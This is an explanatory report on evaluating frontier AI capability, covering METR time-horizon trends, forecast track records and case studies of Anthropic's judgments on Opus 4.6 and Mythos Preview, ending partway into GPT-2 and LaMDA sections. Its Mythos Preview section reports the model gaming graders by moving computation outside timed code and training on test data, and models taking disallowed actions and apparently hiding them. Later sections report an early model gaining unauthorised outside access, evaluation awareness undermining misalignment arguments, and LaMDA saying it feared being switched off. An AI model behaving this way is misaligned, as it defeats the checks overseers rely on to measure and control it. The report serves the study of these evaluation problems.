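The update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These models could not yet supply the tests that are missing for unfamiliar systems. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, which is consistent with the poor performance of AI judges on research proposals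 in *TASTE*. A horizon of 27 hours is therefore weak evidence of how well models perform tasks on which success is hard to define.

### What survives reanalysis

ErnestScribbler's finding that errors in the human times can shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, while barely changing the doubling time, has a simple mathematical explanation. Steady exponential growth means that

log₂ h = a + d / D,

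where d is the release date, D is the doubling time and a is a constant. If every horizon is too high by the same factor c, then log₂ c is added to a, and D stays the same. Kwa and colleagues gave this reason for trusting the trend more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI systems, all of the horizons come out too high together.

An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. At the pace METR reported in November, a forecaster who made this error would misjudge when models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. The same error is more serious for an evaluator who must decide today whether one model's horizon is 10 hours or 23.

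ErnestScribbler also accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR's calculation leaves out. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noisy task lengths lowered the strongest models' horizons. The size and direction of the overall error are therefore unclear.

The doubling time is less stable when the tasks change. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Growth on software tasks is rapid and exponential in all of these checks, but its exact rate varies.

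*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) examined whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. It reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the relationship from the data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

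Their correction mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it hardly changes the figures for the newest ones. They did not dispute that growth has been exponential, but they warned that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI systems may not hold for tasks longer than a day. If 40-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 20-hour ones, a small improvement could double the horizon.

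### The lack of a natural unit

A deeper objection is that no scale for AI ability has equal steps. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts measuring ability with measuring temperature. Each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. We can use the scores to judge who is better, but not by how much.

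An evaluator could honestly describe Opus 4.6 as an unprecedented leap or a modest step, depending on whether they count progress in METR's time horizons in hours or in doublings. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of about 12 hours. That gain of about 6 hours 40 minutes is larger than all earlier progress combined, but it is only about 1.2 doublings, compared with roughly 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5.

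Lewis argues that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has the same problem. Its intervals depend on assumptions about how ability translates into test scores. The speed-up since 2024 appears in both this index and time horizons, but Lewis suggests that a shared measurement fault could have produced it in both, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it seems.

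If Lewis is right, claims that progress in ability itself is steady or accelerating have no firm meaning. Evaluators can still check a prediction that a model completes half of the twelve-hour tasks in a particular set, because the results are observable and no theory of ability is needed. They can't check a general claim drawn from that horizon, such as "twice as capable", in the same way.

### How forecasts have fared

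In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, held a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. These are the combined forecasts for the end of June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
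| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were far too low on mathematics, somewhat too low on the broad exam, nearly right on video and slightly too high on altered images. The mathematics result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. The mathematics forecast was reasonable until Google announced Minerva in the last days of June.

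The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a larger tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in AI put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Knowledge of the subject apparently helped, but both groups were too cautious. They expected faster progress in some climate technologies than occurred, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

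Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is even to score a prediction. In January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year, starting from Opus 4.5. The answer depends heavily on which of METR's doubling times a forecaster extends:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year after 5 hours 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
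| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours. In February Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours on similar tasks, if that could be measured.

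METR's figure of up to 27 hours in November is close to Cotra's January median and far below her March guess. But it comes from new tasks, which may give shorter horizons for the same model. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months throughout the previous year, they grew about tenfold, so the predecessor of a 27-hour model would have been at about 2.7 hours a year earlier. The old tasks put Opus 4.5 at about twice that. The best models might therefore reach about 50 hours on the old tasks, which is between her two forecasts. On either set of tasks, the March revision seems to have gone too far, possibly because Cotra gave so much weight to one model whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

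Other forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that AI systems would score 85% by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that the best score that month was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, so progress had been roughly half as fast as predicted. Another commenter read the scenario's graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released five weeks after that date, was about 1 hour 10 minutes.

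The same scenario's forecast was too cautious in another respect. METR estimated in November 2026 that abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts this progress several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, observed that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year.

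*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that extrapolations of METR's chart are much too high for real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while company work often isn't self-contained or clearly specified, so the comparison is not a fair test of a benchmark forecast. It is still a serious warning to anyone who uses the chart to predict performance at work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, so the difference may lie in the growth rate as well as the level.

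In these cases, benchmark forecasts that were too low missed by more than those that were too high. This gives evaluators a weak reason to leave more room above a forecast than below it. The reason is weak because rapid progress in language models after 2021 would have made almost everyone's predictions too low at the same time. People may also be more likely to write about dramatic misses than about forecasts that were roughly right.

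### When a trend is a fair reference class

Extending a trend is a form of the outside view, with past steps from one model to the next as the reference class. A trend is a reasonable guide when developers made the new model much as they made the earlier ones, the test still has tasks the model fails, and the prediction concerns the kind of task tested. The prediction should also reach only a short way ahead relative to the length of the record. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four statistical models to METR's results. All four fit the past results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

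Suppose ten past models lie within about half a doubling of a trend line. A forecaster who extends the line might give the next model a range of a little over one doubling in either direction. The scatter of the ten models justifies that range only if the next model comes from the same process. If its developer used a new training method, the scatter contains no information about that method's effect, but the calculation still gives the same narrow range.

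Reasoning models are an example of systems that departed from an earlier trend. Epoch AI linked their arrival to the faster pace of progress since 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that o3, an early reasoning model, lay further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). Because the pace had also risen, the old trend would have been further off for each later model.

After such a break, evaluators also do not know which trend to extend, because one unusually strong model could be a single jump before the old pace returns or the start of a faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and argued that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. METR's reading was a pace about twice as fast. The two readings differ little on the existing models, but their forecasts diverge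 more each month.

The claim that first-of-their-kind systems break trends is somewhat circular, because people often call a system the first of its kind after it has broken one. Evaluators need signs they can see before the results are in, such as a new training method, a much larger model or a new way of using computing power. These signs are imperfect, and many new methods change little.

A model that falls exactly on the trend line may still have gained a dangerous skill, because an average can hide a jump in a single ability. If an evaluator writes down the trend's predictions before testing and the first results fall far outside the predicted range, the evaluator should also doubt the trend's predictions for untested abilities.

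## Case reports: two models judged largely by staff opinion and trends

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its newest models could do the work of its own researchers, but it had few tests hard enough for them. The company worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not start such a loop, and in April it judged the same of Claude Mythos Preview. Both times it relied heavily on staff opinion, and for Mythos Preview it also considered the trend across earlier models.

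### Sixteen people and one question about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated as "very low" the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reconstructs the argument as follows. Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers, so it could not automate AI research. Because Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, it concluded that the model could not automate dangerous research elsewhere either.

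Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the claim about entry-level researchers depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

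Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

That was not quite right. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, although the company thought this person was "clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and wanted it to report fifteen people below 50% after the follow-up and one who gave no direct answer. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One missing answer out of sixteen hardly changes the numbers,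 but it means the respondents were not unanimous.

### What the survey could not establish

The answer options were a bigger problem. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked the lowest box. If all sixteen respondents had put it at 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely", even though 40% is not a very low chance. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

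METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated, because it had seen people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful Opus 4.6 was. But the programmers misjudged even the direction of the effect, on work they knew well. METR was especially sceptical that people who had not yet spent much time with a model could judge how much more it might do with better scaffolding.

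The survey's wording may have biased the answers. Its title included the safety level in question, and staff read in the first lines that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could anchor respondents towards understating the model's capabilities, though nobody tested whether it did.

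Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only errors that overstated the risk. If some of the five misunderstood the question, some of the other eleven may have too, for example by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. METR read summaries of the follow-up conversations and saw no sign of strong pressure. It rated the follow-up, the survey's framing and the small sample as minor issues. The sample was in effect smaller than sixteen if colleagues had formed their opinions together.

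Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Research could speed up enormously without being fully automated, for example if AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction. METR agreed that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but also wanted to see an argument for this. It could not supply one itself because it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

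### Why METR accepted the conclusion anyway

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mostly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had only had the Risk Report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient.

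The value of the missing reports depends on how likely people would have been to notice and publish a success. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that the model can automate a dangerous field. If it could, and there was a 90% chance that someone would have reported it by now, the silence lowers the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the chance of a report was only 50%, the suspicion is still about 5.3%. A company that had automated its research might well not report it, so the lower figure may be too optimistic.

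Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released the model, because the months of public use came afterwards. METR's agreement therefore supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6 but not the method Anthropic first used to reach it. The same method could have led to the same conclusion about a dangerous model, and public use would have revealed the error too late.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review. It made no redactions, and METR said it wanted future agreements to drop the general veto.

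### A day of checks before staff could use Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before making an early version widely available to its staff. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. The review was successful, and staff got access on February 24, six weeks before the system card appeared.

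Such a review fills a gap because evaluations usually precede public release, and by then staff may have been running the model for weeks with access to valuable code and computers. However, one day is too short to watch a week-long task and may be too short to catch rare behaviour. Evaluators need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 sessions.

Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions of Mythos Preview. It had also seen its models take clearly disallowed actions in rare cases and, even more rarely, apparently try to hide them. Rare behaviour is what the reviewers were least likely to see in a day, but this doesn't mean they were wrong to let staff use the model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also describes a review before internal deployment, so the Mythos Preview review was not treated as a one-off.

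### A stronger model and similar answers

Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance of having one after three more months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it published the original answers without doing so.

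| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First gave an answer above the lowest option, or at least 50% | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| 95% confidence interval for that share | 11% to 59% | 10% to 53% |
| Follow-up conversations | With those five | None |

Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, yet about the same share of staff thought it might soon replace a junior colleague. Staff may have learned from daily use which parts of a researcher's job models still did badly, or they may have raised their standards as the models improved. The surveys were also too small to track changes from one model to the next, with confidence intervals so wide that the share could have doubled without the change showing up clearly.

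The written comments were probably more useful than the count, because they made claims that other people can test. Respondents said Mythos Preview was worse than an entry-level colleague at managing a vague week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its own work and following instructions.

### Tests that could no longer rule anything out

Anthropic had earlier used a set of research tasks to check whether a model lacked skills needed to speed up AI research. Failure would show that it did. Success was much weaker evidence of ability, because someone can be good at short, well-defined tasks and still be unable to run a research project. Mythos Preview did so well that the tasks could no longer be used to rule out the ability to speed up AI research. The table gives some of the results, with the amount of skilled human work that Anthropic considered equivalent to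 each threshold.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 17× | 34× | 52× | 4× (4 to 8 hours) |
| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

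Even these scores depended on the setup. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped up the program by 427×, more than twice its speedup with the standard setup and more than Mythos Preview's with its own setup.

Mythos Preview also found two ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In one, the model moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. In the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Evaluators who knew only the tricks of earlier models could easily have missed both. Anthropic left the runs that used them out of the scores and had people check the best remaining runs.

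The company had a human baseline for at least one skill in biology, but nothing comparable for the weeks-long work of an AI research team. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to design gene therapies, had given 57 specialists a task in predicting and designing RNA sequences. Mythos Preview's average was in the top quarter of their results, but below the best person's.

### How far the trend bent

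To test whether progress was speeding up, Anthropic built the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from hundreds of benchmarks. It then fitted one straight line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break.

A single strong model can produce a range like this. If the old trend rises by b points a month and the new model lands J points above it, a line drawn to that model from a break T months earlier has a slope of b + J/T. The ratio to the old slope is therefore

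1 + J / (bT).

Suppose the old trend rises by one point a month and the new model is six points above it. The ratio of the new slope to the old is 4 if the break is two months before the new model, 2.5 if it is four months before, and 1.75 if it is eight. Anthropic fitted lines to several models, so its calculation was less sensitive to the choice of break, but an evaluator who chose only one break could still have reported either a modest or a dramatic increase.

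Anthropic checked that it would not have found a similar bend at every earlier release, and repeated the analysis without certain groups of tests and models. The bend remained, but its size varied a lot. Few of the tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview, so its score was uncertain. Anthropic concluded that the model was above the earlier trend and that nobody yet knew whether later models would continue the faster pace.

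### Anthropic's explanation of the jump

Anthropic's threshold would be crossed only if AI had doubled the pace of progress, so a jump alone did not cross it. The company needed to know whether AI systems had caused the jump, and gave four reasons for thinking they had not caused a doubling.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. They said the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

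Another reason was timing, because Mythos Preview's scores reflect the research that went into building it, and any help from AI in that research had come from earlier models. The trend therefore could not yet contain evidence about how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors, so this argument does not show that the model is safe in this respect.

Anthropic also argued that people can become much more productive without research speeding up to the same degree, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. If progress grows as a fixed power α of productivity, a gain of 40 times that only doubles progress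 means that

40^α = 2, so α ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

The reported productivity gain would then have made progress about 30% faster. With an α of 0.4, progress would have been about 74% faster, and with 0.5 it would already have been twice as fast. The conclusion therefore depends on α, which is hard to measure, and on staff estimates of the kind METR distrusts.

Staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks, but Anthropic investigated and found the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. These checks are good evidence that first impressions were too favourable. However, Anthropic acknowledged that it followed up only positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

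### The judgment behind the verdict

Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's experience with Mythos Preview. They had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going.

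Anthropic gave examples of failures from real work. The user caught four factual errors in a long technical tutorial Mythos Preview wrote, and a requested "triple-check" found four more. When asked whether a piece of software accepted two user messages in a row, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers before a quick test settled it. In another session, it ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving a program, mostly rerunning identical code to try for a lucky measurement.

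Selected examples cannot show how often a model fails, and better scaffolding might have prevented some of the failures. On scaffolding, Anthropic replied that several full-time employees had been working on such problems for months without solving them. An outside group had seen similar weaknesses when it gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. It still rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, and an experienced engineer would have needed an estimated several days to a week to find those four. The model was also short of time and might have done better with more.

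Anthropic's reliance on daily use was reasonable because the staff were doing the work that the model might automate, and they often found out within minutes whether its output was any good. After six weeks they had more relevant practice with this model than anyone outside the company could have had. But nobody else can easily check one official's impression of many people's experience. Anthropic conceded this weakness and held its conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

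### Faults that came to light late

Anthropic also disclosed that, late in the evaluation, it had found oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor models by reading their written reasoning. It was not confident that it had found every such problem.

The system card mentions two smaller faults that could have made models look weaker than they were. Some tests limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, and a grader in a cybersecurity benchmark marked some successful answers as wrong. Anthropic reran the affected research tests for Opus 4.6, and its earlier conclusions did not change.

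A more serious incident occurred in January 2026, before the judgment on Opus 4.6, when an early version of the model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three similar incidents but had not covered this one. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

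The incident shows that evaluators can miss an important fact about a model even when it is in their own records. Preparing evidence for an outsider helped uncover the fact in this case. The incident has little bearing on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research.

### When outside evaluators run short of tests too

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR gave a newer model, Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, but it sometimes misread complicated instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the results being roughly in line with the trend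 and on a little additional information from Anthropic.

The September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 relied even more on the developer. METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests over ten working days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

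A second opinion based on the first evaluator's data protects against errors in reasoning much better than against errors in the data. METR could weigh the evidence differently, as it had with the survey on Opus 4.6. But if a fault in Anthropic's testing had lowered many of the 212 scores, METR would probably have underestimated the model too.

### The October review of misalignment risk

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the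 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

If the risk is thought to be low mainly because models have limited capability, that conclusion weakens as models improve. It also depends on judgments like those about Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. An evaluator who overestimates a model's limitations would then also underestimate the risk from misalignment.

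Anthropic gave four arguments against severe, hidden misalignment. It considered that two made such misalignment unlikely and the other two made it only somewhat unlikely. If the four are independent and each cuts the odds by a factor of three, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But if a model could defeat all four by behaving well only when it recognises a test, the combined effect might be little more than a factor of three. Anthropic listed this kind of evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

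Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### The November assessment and its missing evidence

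METR then studied research acceleration with far better access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

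METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but the estimate was quite uncertain. The AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone can still be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but that this reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

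METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. This gives some support to Anthropic's claim in April that the jump in Mythos Preview came from human research. It is also consistent with the company's warning that the model's own contribution would show up only later.

It was much less clear whether Anthropic had since crossed its threshold. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, just short of the doubling that Anthropic set as its threshold in April. With the same 80% share, the figure is about 1.3 if progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, and 2.6 if it is 3 times as fast. Anthropic had updated the threshold by August, so this calculation applies only to the earlier definition. METR agreed in its *Review of the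 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the acceleration assessment that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Readers cannot settle this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a commercial reason but also a reasonable safety concern for a company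 worried about how fast AI is advancing.

Because of the redactions, the public has to rely on METR's judgment in place of the missing data. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts who saw all the evidence might therefore reach a different conclusion.

Even a short summary can change the impression an estimate gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading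 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Suppose, for example, that the central estimate is 1.95 and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Less than two" correctly describes the estimate, but the true figure still has about a 43% chance of being above two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, though not to zero. In both this case and the misalignment review, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version, but two examples from one company are too few to show a general pattern.

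### One unusually open developer

Most of this record exists because Anthropic published its reasoning and let METR criticise it. A developer that ran a worse survey and kept it private would have attracted no criticism. Neither the number of flaws found at Anthropic nor its openness therefore shows whether its evaluations are better or worse than those of other companies.

The documents are good evidence of which considerations decided a case and where the reasoning was weak, but evaluators cannot estimate an error rate from them. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but even a poor method would be likely to produce one apparently correct verdict if most models at that stage were safe. To learn how well staff opinion detects dangerous models, evaluators would need to check whether staff recognised the dangerous ability in models that had it.

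METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from mid-February to mid-March 2026. The pilot assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act without permission, rather than whether one new model could automate research. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, none of the four companies had withheld information important to the report's conclusions.

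## Observation after release: early judgments compared with later experience

Months of public use helped METR judge Opus 4.6. Such experience can show that an early judgment was a false alarm, which credits a system with a danger or ability it lacks, or false reassurance, which overlooks a fault or danger it has. Between 2019 and 2026, staff at three AI developers made four well-known judgments with little precedent. Later use corrected one of them within days, but it is harder to tell whether the other three were right.

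### GPT-2 and the misuse that did not appear

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI had read a lot of the model's output and knew that it could write a coherent page, but also that it repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water. The company did not know how people would misuse a fluent text generator, because nobody had released one before. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that there were no historical examples to go by.

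TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* reported that OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abusive or fake content. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and at first released one about 8% of that size. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics who study language processing. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Specialists therefore disagreed about how new GPT-2 was, as well as how dangerous it was.

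OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and looked for misuse. By August 2019 it had found no malicious use of the public versions, and it knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's research or misuse of the half-size version gave it reason not to. It published the model in November. By then it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused it.

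Experience from these nine months covered only the smaller versions, but the half-size one was probably a fair substitute for the full model. When researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible the models' texts were, the half-size version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full one 6.91, so a propagandist would have gained little by waiting for the full model.

A greater weakness is that OpenAI might not have noticed misuse. Synced (2019) reports that in the same follow-up, OpenAI found that people considered GPT-2's texts convincing and that detecting them was challenging. Suppose 20 spammers had used the model and each had a 5% chance of being exposed. The chance that all of them escaped exposure would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 200 spammers, it would be less than one in 20,000. OpenAI's search was therefore good evidence against widespread misuse but weak evidence against a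 few isolated cases.

The GPT-2 decision looks like a false alarm about that particular model, though OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible. Someone who puts the chance of serious misuse at 10% can reasonably delay a release for a few months, even though nine times out of ten no serious misuse will follow. OpenAI also expected the risk to grow as text generators became more reliable and coherent. The kind of misuse it had foreseen appeared several years and several models later. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its much stronger newer models, though it did not think the models had noticeably increased the operations' audiences.

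### LaMDA and a question without an agreed test

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to the company's conversational model LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. Its replies included claims that it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own, and he told his managers in April 2022.

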